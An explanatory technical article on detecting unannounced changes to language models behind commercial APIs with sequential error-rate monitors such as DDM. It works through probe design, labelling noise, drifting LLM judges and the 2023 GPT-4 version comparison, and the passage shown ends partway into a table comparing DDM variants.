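# Detecting unannounced changes in AI models served through an API with sequential error-rate monitors

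## What can change behind a fixed model name, and what a monitor has to decide

Companies that develop large language models sell access to them mainly through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a request over the internet and gets generated text back. Because the customer never has a copy of the model, the provider can replace it, edit the instructions that go with each request, or alter the software that runs it without changing the model name in the customer's code.

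A customer or an outside auditor can look for such a change by keeping a running record of right and wrong answers and watching for a shift in the error rate. Statisticians and computer scientists have long had rules for doing this, and two of the best known come from machine learning on data streams. DDM, the Drift Detection Method (2004), compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing (2007), compares the older and newer parts of a stretch of recent data. No published study appears to have run either on a live language-model API, so the case for using them there rests on proofs, trials with other kinds of data, and API studies that used other tests.

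### Endpoints, aliases and snapshots

An endpoint is the address and model name to which a customer sends requests. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to any model. For example, requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Other names belong to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider presents as fixed, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI warns in its API reference that the same messages may work differently after a move from one snapshot to the next. The customer normally chooses when to make that move, whereas the provider chooses when to point an alias to a different model.

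Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the alias deepseek-chat at eleven new models or versions in turn, two of them a week apart in September 2025. The company's *Change Log* (2026) lists every switch, but a program that called deepseek-chat throughout needed no edits and would have given its owner no sign of the changes.

A date in a model's name makes it more likely that the model stays fixed, but doesn't guarantee it. In 2025 a customer asked on Google's developer forum (*Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*) why the answers from a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had come to resemble those of the general version. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the company had redirected the dated name. Another user reported requesting the 03-25 preview and receiving a response marked 05-06 (*Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*).

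*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists the people who still rely on these model names: developers who don't want their applications to break, researchers who need to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and assume the company keeps serving it.

### What can alter the answers

The most obvious thing that can change is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how likely the model is to produce each next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training changes the weights. So does quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. The rounding shifts every probability slightly, which changes some answers. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may quantize models without announcing it, or switch to lighter models when traffic peaks.

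Other changes don't alter the weights. A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's own, and adding one sentence to it can change the answers. A safety filter checks inputs or outputs and may return a refusal where the model would have answered. DeepSeek began offering such a filter in November 2026 as an option customers could switch on. A provider could also apply one to all customers, or suddenly make it stricter. A single model name may also cover several models, with a rule that sends each request to one of them.

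Changes or faults in the systems that run a model can also alter its behaviour without anyone intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists graphics-chip selection, compiler settings, the version of the chip maker's software, and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

A monitor has to compare distributions of answers, rather than check that a single answer stays the same, because models normally draw each token at random from their probabilities. Even with the random draw switched off, the probabilities vary slightly, because a server processes requests in batches, the other requests in the batch affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different chips. Both papers led by Chauvin pose the problem as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that nothing has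 changed, and neither tries to distinguish a new model from a new server.

### Announced and silent changes

A silent change is a change in an endpoint's behaviour that the provider does not tell customers about. Many changes are announced. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go automatically to gemini-3.8-flash (Google, 2026). On 10 September, DeepSeek had retired its V4 Flash model and, for compatibility, routed the name deepseek-v4-flash to the newer V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. Anyone who read the notice knew the date and the replacement.

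Announcements can also mislead. In its release notice of the same day, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 14 September it would route all requests for the larger deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash as well. It then dropped the plan, citing user demand, and kept V4 Pro in service. The original plan is still in the notice, and the correction appears only in the change log. An auditor who relied on the notice would look for a change on 14 September, when, according to the public record, none occurred.

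The best-documented cases of silent changes come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change and bypassed the normal review (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*). According to the company's statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change was to the bot's prompt and was made at about 3:15 that morning. Users noticed the odd replies and shared screenshots.

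In the second case, in July, the bot posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to surrounding code had brought old instructions back into use, and that the update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI also said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" (The Hill, *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'*).

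Both incidents concerned the bot on the social network X, and the accounts don't imply that customers of xAI's API received the same instructions. A change can go unannounced without any plan to deceive, since xAI's own reviewers had not approved the one in May. Disclosure can also be incomplete. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but in July the programmer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence the company blamed for the second incident was missing from the published history.

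Users caught both faults because the output was obviously wrong. If a model starts getting five more answers in a hundred wrong, no single answer would reveal the change. How often API providers make these less obvious changes has to be measured, and Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 survey of live endpoints found dozens of suspected ones.

### Concept drift, turned around

DDM and ADWIN were developed for a different problem, concept drift, which is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, especially in which answer is correct for a given input. For example, a company might train a spam filter on last year's mail. The filter stays the same, but spammers change their wording, and wording that was once typical of harmless messages now appears in spam. The filter's error rate rises, which signals that the company should retrain it.

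In symbols, let *D*ₜ be the distribution from which question *x* and correct answer *y* come at time *t*, and let *f*ₜ be the model in use. The error rate is

*p*ₜ = Pr( *f*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *y* ), with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*ₜ.

Data-stream learning deals with a known *f* and a changing *D*. For a model behind an API, the tester can instead hold *D* constant by drawing questions from a fixed pool with a fixed answer key. A lasting shift in *p*ₜ must then come from *f*ₜ, which the customer cannot inspect. A detector receives only ones and zeros and works the same way in both settings, so methods built for concept drift are candidates here.

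Monitoring a model behind an API differs from monitoring a spam filter, even if the arithmetic is the same. The API tester chooses the questions and how often to ask them, whereas the filter's owner must take the mail as it comes. A fall in the error rate, which the filter's owner would welcome, is as much evidence of a change to the tester as a rise. The API customer also can't retrain the model, so they respond to an alarm by complaining, testing again or switching suppliers.

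All this depends on the questions and their correct answers staying fixed. The error rate on customers' everyday traffic can rise because customers have started asking harder questions, and the correct answer to a question about who holds some office can change at the next election. Even with fixed questions, an error-rate monitor misses some changes. In the API papers, two models are equal only if they give the same distribution of answers to every prompt, but an error rate is a single number. If an update makes a model fail on different questions but equally many of them, or makes it ruder but no less accurate, *p*ₜ stays the same and no error-rate monitor can detect the update.

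### The terms, and a running example

A probe is a request sent to measure the model rather than to use its answer. An error stream is the sequence of results in order, with 1 for each wrong response and 0 for each right one. The change point is the moment the distribution behind the stream changes. A detector is a rule for deciding, after each item in the stream, whether to raise an alarm.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and the average run length is the expected number of observations before one occurs. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. If the change comes after probe 500 and the alarm at probe 740, the delay is 240 probes, or ten days at one probe an hour. Grok's July fault lasted 16 hours, so a monitor on that schedule would have collected 16 answers before the fault ended.

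Suppose a model errs on 10% of probes and, after a silent change, on 15%. A five-point difference is plausible for a change of version. When DeepSeek moved deepseek-chat to a new version in March 2025, it reported a rise from 75.9% to 81.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That change was an improvement, unlike the one supposed here. The same update raised the score on a set of competition mathematics problems by almost twenty points, so the size of a change depends heavily on which questions are used as probes. Subtler alterations, such as slightly coarser rounding of the weights, may move an error rate far less.

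A hundred probes sounds like a decent sample. If each probe errs independently with probability *p*, the error rate observed over *n* probes has a standard error of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 0.03, or three percentage points; with *p* = 0.15 it is about 3.6 points. So in a batch of 100, the unchanged model typically makes between 7 and 13 errors and the changed model between 11 and 19, and these ranges overlap. By exact binomial calculation, the unchanged model makes 15 or more errors in about 7% of batches, and the changed model makes 10 or fewer in about 10%. A tester who wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm must set the alarm at 16 errors, which the changed model reaches in only 43% of batches.

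The calculation also understates the difficulty, because it treats the old rate of 10% as known. If the baseline is estimated from a batch of 100 probes, the difference between the two batches has a standard error of about 4.7 points, nearly as large as the change. Detecting the change 90% of the time with a 5% risk of false alarm takes roughly 360 probes if the baseline is known, and about 750 in each batch if it has to be estimated. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples these numbers.

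Small samples can make ordinary variation look like a model change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) ran 25 coding prompts three to five times each on several Claude models. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which the paper interprets as a possible silent change of infrastructure. That may be right, but the paper also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so an unchanged model could easily have produced the single new failure.

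A monitor also keeps running after the first batch. Suppose it sends probes in batches of 100 and raises an alarm whenever the errors in a batch reach a chosen threshold. The table gives the results for the running example, assuming that the baseline error rate is known to be 10% and that the change happens at the start of a batch.

| Errors in 100 that raise an alarm | Chance per batch before the change | Average run length, in probes | Chance per batch after the change | Mean detection delay, in probes |
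|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 12% | 800 | 65% | 150 |
| 16 or more | 4% | 2,500 | 43% | 230 |
| 18 or more | 1% | 10,000 | 24% | 420 |
| 20 or more | 0.2% | 50,000 | 11% | 940 |

The 4% risk that seemed acceptable for a single test means a false alarm every 25 batches on average, or about one a month for somebody who runs a batch a day. Raising the threshold to 20 errors makes false alarms rare but quadruples the detection delay. Every detector faces some version of this trade-off, and a better detector has a shorter delay for the same average run length.

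Testing fixed batches separately discards evidence that accumulates across them. With batches of 100 probes and an alarm threshold of 16 errors, two consecutive batches with 15 errors each raise no alarm, although an unchanged model would make 30 or more errors in 200 probes less than 2% of the time. A detector that carries evidence forward from one probe to the next can use the errors from both batches.

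## Turning API responses into a stream of errors

A detector that accumulates evidence across probes needs a running record of errors. To produce it, the tester chooses a probe, sends it to the endpoint, labels the response right or wrong, and passes the label to the detector as a one or zero. The first three steps determine which changes can show up in the stream. If done carelessly, they also cause alarms when the model hasn't changed.

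### Live traffic or a fixed set of probes

The most obvious source of questions is the traffic users already send. It adds nothing to the API bill and covers the tasks the customer cares about. But the mix of questions can shift, which can change the error rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones. If three quarters of the questions are easy, its error rate is 10%. If users start asking easy and hard questions equally often, the rate becomes 15%, the same increase as in the running example. Live questions also rarely come with known answers, so labels arrive late or not at all.

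A fixed set of probes with known answers avoids both problems. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for company chatbots that runs its full set of tests every day and treats any newly failing test as a sign of drift. This rule doesn't account for chance. If an unchanged model passes each of 100 tests with 99% probability, at least one will fail on about 63% of days. AI Stupid Level, a public website, takes a more statistical approach. According to its *AI drift detection*, the site tests models on coding every four hours and on reasoning and tool use once a day, with a smaller hourly check for sharp drops, and runs change detectors on the results.

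Probing can be cheap if the answers are short. As a baseline for their method, Chauvin and colleagues used 100 algebra questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and limited the model to five tokens per answer. They estimated that hourly sampling would cost $332 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Questions that need long reasoning would cost far more.

### Repeated questions and random draws

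Standard analyses of error-rate detectors assume that errors are independent and have the same probability at every step until the change point. Going through a fixed list in the same order breaks this assumption. Suppose the model always gets the first 90 questions on a list of 100 right and the last ten wrong. The stream is then 90 zeros followed by ten ones, repeated on every pass. Its average error rate is 10%, but if errors were independent at that rate, the chance of any particular ten probes all being wrong would be one in ten billion. A detector would probably raise a false alarm at the end of the first pass. Few lists are that extreme, but a list sorted by subject or difficulty has a milder form of the same problem.

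Totals for whole passes have the opposite problem, because they vary too little. If the model errs on question *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the other questions, the number of errors in one pass has variance

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),

which is never more than the binomial variance *n p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average of the *p*ᵢ. In the example above the variance is zero: every pass has exactly ten errors, so an eleventh would prove that something had changed. A detector set up for binomial variation would ignore it. If the model instead always gets 80 questions right and errs half the time on the other 20, the standard deviation is 2.2 errors per pass, compared with 3 for a binomial count.

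The usual remedy is to draw each probe at random, with replacement, from a pool of questions. If the model's answers don't depend on one another, each probe then has the same error probability *p̄*, whatever came before it. This holds even if the pool is small, but a large pool covers more kinds of behaviour and makes the probes harder for a provider to recognise.

Drawing questions at random brings back the full binomial variation that repeating the same questions avoids. To keep the advantage of repetition, a tester can compare whole passes question by question, as Chauvin and colleagues did with the algebra questions. They collected ten answers to each question from both versions of a model and averaged the absolute differences in accuracy. This measure also detects a change in which questions a model fails, even if the number of failures stays the same. However, it compares two batches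 and doesn't produce a stream of independent errors.

Drawing questions at random does not remove dependence between errors that comes from the servers. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults, in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault raised the error rate from 10% to 20% on 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise only to 11.6%. If one customer's requests kept going to the faulty servers, that customer would get a cluster of errors while others noticed nothing. Spreading probes across the day and several accounts would make the stream more representative.

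The tester also has to decide in advance how to handle responses that contain no answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured ordinary variation by sending the same prompts 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini and to a Llama model, and excluded refusals and API errors. In a monitor, excluding these responses could hide a change. If a model begins refusing a tenth of the questions and the tester drops those responses, the stream gets shorter but its error rate may not change.

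### Labels from answer keys, programs and people

An answer key works for questions whose correct answer is a letter, a number or a short phrase. A program extracts the model's answer and compares it with the key. Extraction can fail even when the answer is right, for example if the program expects a single letter and the model starts writing a full sentence.

For code, the label can come from unit tests, small programs that run the generated code and check what it does. These tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require details missing from the prompt. Others pass incomplete code because they check too little of the requested feature. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks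 as broken, while the software engineers it hired identified 249, with five engineers reviewing each suspect task.

A format check tests whether a response has the required form, such as valid JSON (a standard data format) or code with no surrounding explanation. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether the content is correct. People can label responses that no program can, but their time is expensive and they don't always agree. OpenAI's engineers were more likely than its automated review to flag a task as broken, and the two often disagreed about the kind of fault.

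The effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the chance that the labelling marks a right answer wrong, and *b* the chance that it marks a wrong answer right. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the error rate in the stream is

*q* = *a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*p* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

Bad labels don't add false alarms to a detector calibrated on the stream itself as long as *a* and *b* stay constant, because *q* then changes only when *p* does. But they make changes harder to detect. With *a* and *b* both at 10%, a rise in the true error rate from 10% to 15% appears in the stream as a rise from 18% to 22%. If the baseline is known, detecting this rise 90% of the time with a 5% risk of false alarm takes about 850 probes, compared with 360 with perfect labels.

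### When the judge is also behind an API

Many testers use a second language model to judge essays, summaries and other open-ended answers. If the judge also runs behind an API, the share of correct answers it marks wrong (*a*) and the share of errors it misses (*b*) can change without notice. Suppose an update makes the judge stricter, raising *a* from 2% to 8% while *b* stays at 10%. If the model under test still errs on 10% of probes, the error rate in the stream rises from 10.8% to 16.2%. A detector would be right to raise an alarm, since the stream did change, but the tester would blame the model under test instead of the judge.

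Shifts this large are realistic. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models, including five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, grade 2,377 student essays. In all five pairs, the newer model was measurably harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Correlation with human scores is a poor way to detect such shifts. It ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across the twelve models, although some were more than 200 points apart on the same essays.

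A tester can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals to three pairs of successive open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma model seemed stricter, but the difference was clear only on a small set of proposals chosen for testing. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though its written comments still varied between proposals. If a tester used a pass mark to turn those scores into right or wrong labels, nearly every label would be the same. Both papers compared models with different names, so they show how large the effect of a silent swap could be but not how often providers make one.

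Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a small Qwen judge picked the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it kept making the same mistakes. They also describe a fault in their software for staging debates between judges. When it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. In a monitor, a rule like that would make a change in the judge's formatting look like a change in the model under test.

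A better safeguard is to keep a set of old answers with human scores (anchors) and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the answers are fixed, the judge must have changed if the gap between its scores and the human ones changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated streams built from two existing datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. Partway through each stream, Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer one that was slightly more lenient on most criteria. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every twenty items, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

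Li then told the original judge to grade more strictly, which lowered the scores enough to set off the main quality monitor as well. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor or up to 300 items after it. On chatbot answers, the rule gave the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the product had also got worse, but in that case the rule is designed to report only the change in the judge. A tester who gets that verdict would therefore have to fix the judge and then check the product again.

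Smaller shifts take more anchors to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes of judge, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Alternatively, the tester can download an open-weight judge and keep that exact copy, as Zhang and Yang did. No provider can then replace the judge, although an open-weight judge may be less capable.

### Separate streams for separate kinds of error

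Combining every kind of failure in one stream can hide a large change. Suppose a model gives wrong answers on 6% of probes, refuses 2% and gets the format wrong on another 2%. After an update, the figures are 3%, 6% and 1%. The total is 10% both times, so a detector on the combined stream cannot detect the change. A detector on refusals alone could detect it in about 200 probes, with the same risks of error as before.

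Monitoring each topic separately can also catch changes that a pooled monitor misses. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell on only one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately could detect it at the same rates. When Chishti and colleagues compared several Claude models, they found that database and authentication code stayed stable while tasks with structured output changed more. One model wrapped its output in extra fields, and another wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python. The AI Stupid Level site runs a separate detector on each of its three test suites and never combines them.

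Every extra stream adds another chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 23% chance of producing at least one. To limit this, Li's monitor divides a fixed total risk among its streams, which makes each stream slower to raise an alarm.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of an API model with its own later version, and it shows how much the results depend on the probes and labels. The study compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. Chishti and colleagues cite one of the results as drift "without any version change", but the two versions were dated snapshots that customers could choose between. The study also took only two measurements, three months apart, so it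 had no continuous stream to monitor.

The most striking result in the first version of the paper came from 500 questions asking whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version answered yes or no without reasoning. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that an online checker accepted fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

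In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. They tried 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really checking for factors. They also objected to the programming result. The June version had begun putting formatting marks before and after its code, which the checker rejected, and the original paper hadn't tested whether the code was correct with the surrounding text removed.

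Chen and colleagues revised the paper that October. They added composite numbers and several new tasks, and rechecked the code without the surrounding text. The table lists GPT-4's results, with the original test on primes for comparison.

| Test | What the percentage measures | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime and composite numbers | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
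| Code, exactly as returned | Accepted by the checker | 52% | 10% |
| Code, without surrounding text | Accepted by the checker | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-poll questions | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches with the key | 1.2% | 37.8% |

A detector running on the primes alone would have raised an alarm within a few probes of the switch, and the alarm would have been correct because the model's behaviour had changed. On composites alone, the error rate would have fallen. With equal numbers of both, a model that switched from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would be wrong half the time before and after, so its overall error rate would not change. The revised test still found a large drop in accuracy, perhaps partly because its composites were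 easier. One of the paper's examples, 4323, is divisible by 3, and Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left out such numbers.

The effects of more refusals on the error rate could cancel in a similar way, so a monitor that combined two sets of questions could miss the change entirely. Chen and colleagues labelled responses to 100 sensitive questions by hand and found that GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. A tester would count this as an improvement, since the model was not supposed to answer these questions. But the model also became less willing to answer the opinion poll, which would count as a failure.

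A small net change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If all of those went from right to wrong or the reverse, about 8% of the answers got worse and 4% got better. Some answers would have changed without any update. In the paper's opinion poll results for GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

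A rise in errors can therefore reflect a real change in behaviour without any loss of ability. Another of the new tests required a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of GPT-4's responses that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the word. A person would hardly notice, but a program that expected lower case would stop working. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that when an old prompt stops working in a product built on these models, it's little comfort to the user that the model still has the ability.

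For code, a tester can label each response twice, once as it arrived and once after removing any text around the code. Between March and June, GPT-4's error rate would have risen from 48% to 90% by the first label and fallen from 48% to 30% by the second. With 50 problems, the fall is less than two standard errors and could be chance, but the rise is far too large to be chance. Comparing the two streams would have suggested that formatting caused the rise.

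## DDM: comparing the running error rate with its lowest value

DDM averages all the labels since monitoring began, stores the average's lowest value, and raises an alarm when the average rises far enough above that value. Gama, Medas and colleagues designed it for programs that keep learning from a stream of examples and need to know when their old training data are out of date (*Learning with Drift Detection*, 2004).

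### The rule, step by step

After *i* labels, the running error rate *p*ᵢ is the number of errors divided by *i*. Its standard deviation is

*s*ᵢ = √( *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *i* ).

This is the formula used earlier for a batch of 100 probes, except that the batch now keeps growing. Whenever *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ falls below its previous lowest value, the detector stores the current pair as *p*ₘᵢₙ and *s*ₘᵢₙ. After each label it checks two conditions:

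- Warning: *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 2*s*ₘᵢₙ
- Alarm: *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ

Suppose a model has made 200 errors in 2,000 probes, and *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ is at its lowest value so far. Then *p*ₘᵢₙ is 10% and *s*ₘᵢₙ is 0.67 percentage points, so the warning comes when *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ reaches 11.34% and the alarm when it reaches 12.01%.

If the error rate falls back after a warning, Gama and colleagues treat the warning as false. If the error rate reaches the alarm level, the program trains a new model on the examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm, and the detector resets. An API customer can send probes faster after a warning and use the time of the warning as a rough date for the change.

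Gama and colleagues attach confidence levels of 95% and 99% to the two conditions, but these are not false-alarm rates for a running monitor. Because *s*ᵢ appears on the left-hand side, a rise in *p*ᵢ of only about two standard deviations above the minimum may cause an alarm, and the detector repeats the check after every label. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) criticize most drift detectors for giving users no control over how often false alarms occur.

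### The original experiments

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with known change points, using a perceptron (a simple linear classifier), a neural network and a decision tree. Each stretch between changes had 1,000 examples. On one dataset, the neural network's final error rate was 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. The perceptron improved much less, and on three of the eight datasets it did slightly worse with DDM.

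Another test of DDM used 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. The task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. A decision tree trained on all the data had an error rate of 18.7% on the last day. A tree trained only on the data since DDM's last alarm had an error rate of 10.4%, which equalled the best result found by trying every week as the start of the training data. Nobody knows whether or when the market changed, so this result shows that DDM helped select useful training data but not that its alarms were correct.

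On ADULT, a set of census records collected at one time, DDM never raised an alarm. Gama and colleagues take this as evidence that DDM resists false alarms, though the result comes from only one dataset and one type of learner.

The artificial changes were also much larger than a typical model update. In six of the eight datasets, the change reversed the classification, so every positive example became negative. A classifier that had been wrong 5% of the time would then be wrong 95% of the time. If that happened after 1,000 examples, DDM's formula would trigger an alarm about 15 examples later, but a rise from 10% to 15% would be much harder to detect.

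### A model that does not learn from the probes

DDM relies on a result from learning theory. As *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) summarises it, a learner's error rate falls as it sees more examples, as long as they come from a stable distribution. The lowest error rate so far then marks how much the learner has learned, and a significant rise above it suggests that what it learned no longer applies.

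A tester's probes normally don't change a model behind an API, so its error probability stays flat until the provider changes something, and the running rate fluctuates around it. The stored minimum therefore depends partly on luck, most of all at the start. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, the manual page for a widely used Python version, sets a default minimum of 30 observations before the detector can react, because a single observation has so much weight early on. But the chance of getting the first 30 probes all right is 4% for a model that errs on 10% of probes and 55% for one that errs on 2%. If that happens, both stored values are zero and the next error raises an alarm.

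Later luck can make the detector quicker or slower. Suppose the model makes only 14 errors in its first 200 probes and then returns to its usual 10%. The stored minimum is 7%, but *s*ₘᵢₙ is also large because it comes from few probes, and the alarm line stays at 12.4%. If the lucky spell instead leaves 40 errors after 500 probes, the line stays at 11.6%. An unchanged model makes 14 or fewer errors in 200 probes about 9% of the time, and 40 or fewer in 500 probes about 8% of the time. If the error rate rises to 15% after probe 2,000, the alarm comes after about 1,160 further probes with the 12.4% line and about 510 with the 11.6% line.

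A tester can reduce the influence of early luck by collecting a baseline before the checks begin. An example in the documentation of Frouros, another Python library, does this for an already trained classifier by setting the minimum number of observations to the size of a warm-up dataset, so the detector starts checking only when the warm-up ends. The same setup suits an API model, although a lucky or unlucky warm-up still shifts the baseline.

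### How long the running example takes

The delay is easiest to calculate on the expected path, where the model makes exactly 10% errors before the change and exactly 15% after it. With *N* stable probes before the change and *m* after it, the running error rate is

*p* = 0.10 + 0.05 × *m* / (*N* + *m*).

After 2,000 stable probes, the alarm line is at 12.01%. After another 786 probes, the running rate is 11.41% and its standard deviation is 0.60 points, so their sum just crosses the line. The table gives the delay for other histories. Real delays would vary widely around these figures.

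| Stable probes before the change | Probes from change to warning | Probes from change to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 212 | 812 |
| 1,000 | 255 | 699 |
| 2,000 | 326 | 786 |
| 20,000 | 898 | 1,881 |

At one probe an hour, 786 probes take about 33 days and 1,881 take about 78. When the model changes after 2,000 stable probes, the warning comes almost two weeks later, so a tester who used the warning to date the change would be wrong by that much.

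A short history makes the baseline uncertain, which raises the alarm line. With fewer than about 300 stable probes, the expected running error rate never reaches that line after the model's error rate rises to 15%.

A long history slows the detector for a different reason. In Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, the data behind DDM's average form a window with a fixed starting point and an end that keeps moving forward. Every new error has to shift an average that includes all the old answers. More data also lower the alarm line, since *s*ₘᵢₙ shrinks with the square root of *N*, but the weight of the old answers grows with *N* itself. For a long history and a rise of size *δ*, the delay is roughly

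2√( *p*(1 − *p*)*N* ) / *δ*,

so four times as much quiet history roughly doubles it. Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, describe the same weakness, that DDM can become insensitive over long periods.

This can make DDM miss even a complete breakdown. Suppose that after 2,000 stable hourly probes, a fault makes every answer wrong for 16 hours, the length of Grok's fault in July 2025. The probability that an unchanged model would give 16 wrong answers in a row is one in ten quadrillion. DDM would give a warning at the fifteenth error, but it would need 30 errors to raise an alarm, and the fault would end after 16.

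### Improvements and changes that cancel out

DDM detects only increases in the error rate. If an update cuts the rate from 15% to 10%, DDM raises no alarm, even though an API tester would want to know about the change.

DDM also takes longer to detect a later decline if it has missed an improvement. Suppose a model errs on 15% of 2,000 probes, improves to 10% for the next 2,000, and then goes back to 15%. The running rate is 12.5% when the model gets worse again, because it still includes the early errors. DDM then needs about 3,500 probes to raise an alarm, more than four times as many as it would need if the model had started at 10% and risen to 15% after 2,000 probes.

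To detect improvements as well, the tester can run a second copy of DDM on the reversed stream, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that an improvement raises the rate DDM tracks. The second copy needs no extra probes, but it adds its own false alarms.

Like any error-rate monitor, the pair still misses a change that doesn't affect the overall error rate. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that DDM misses a change in a classifier's false positives and false negatives unless their sum changes.

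Researchers disagree about how much a change matters when it leaves the error rate the same. Ross and colleagues call such cases very rare and leave them out, since accuracy doesn't suffer. Lu, Lu and colleagues, in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, find that error-rate detectors often miss the early stage of a drift, when the data have changed but the error rate hasn't. Ross and colleagues' choice is reasonable if the aim is to maintain accuracy, but an auditor who wants to know whether a company still serves the model it had tested can't dismiss a change just because the error rate stayed the same.

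### What the variants repair

Three later detectors, EDDM, HDDM and RDDM, keep DDM's warning and alarm levels but change the statistic or the history used to compute it. The table applies their formulas to the running example, again on the expected path and with published or default settings. Their false alarm rates differ, so the detector with the shortest delay isn't necessarily the best.

| Detector | Delay after 2,000 stable probes | Delay after 20,000 stable probes |
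|---|---|---|
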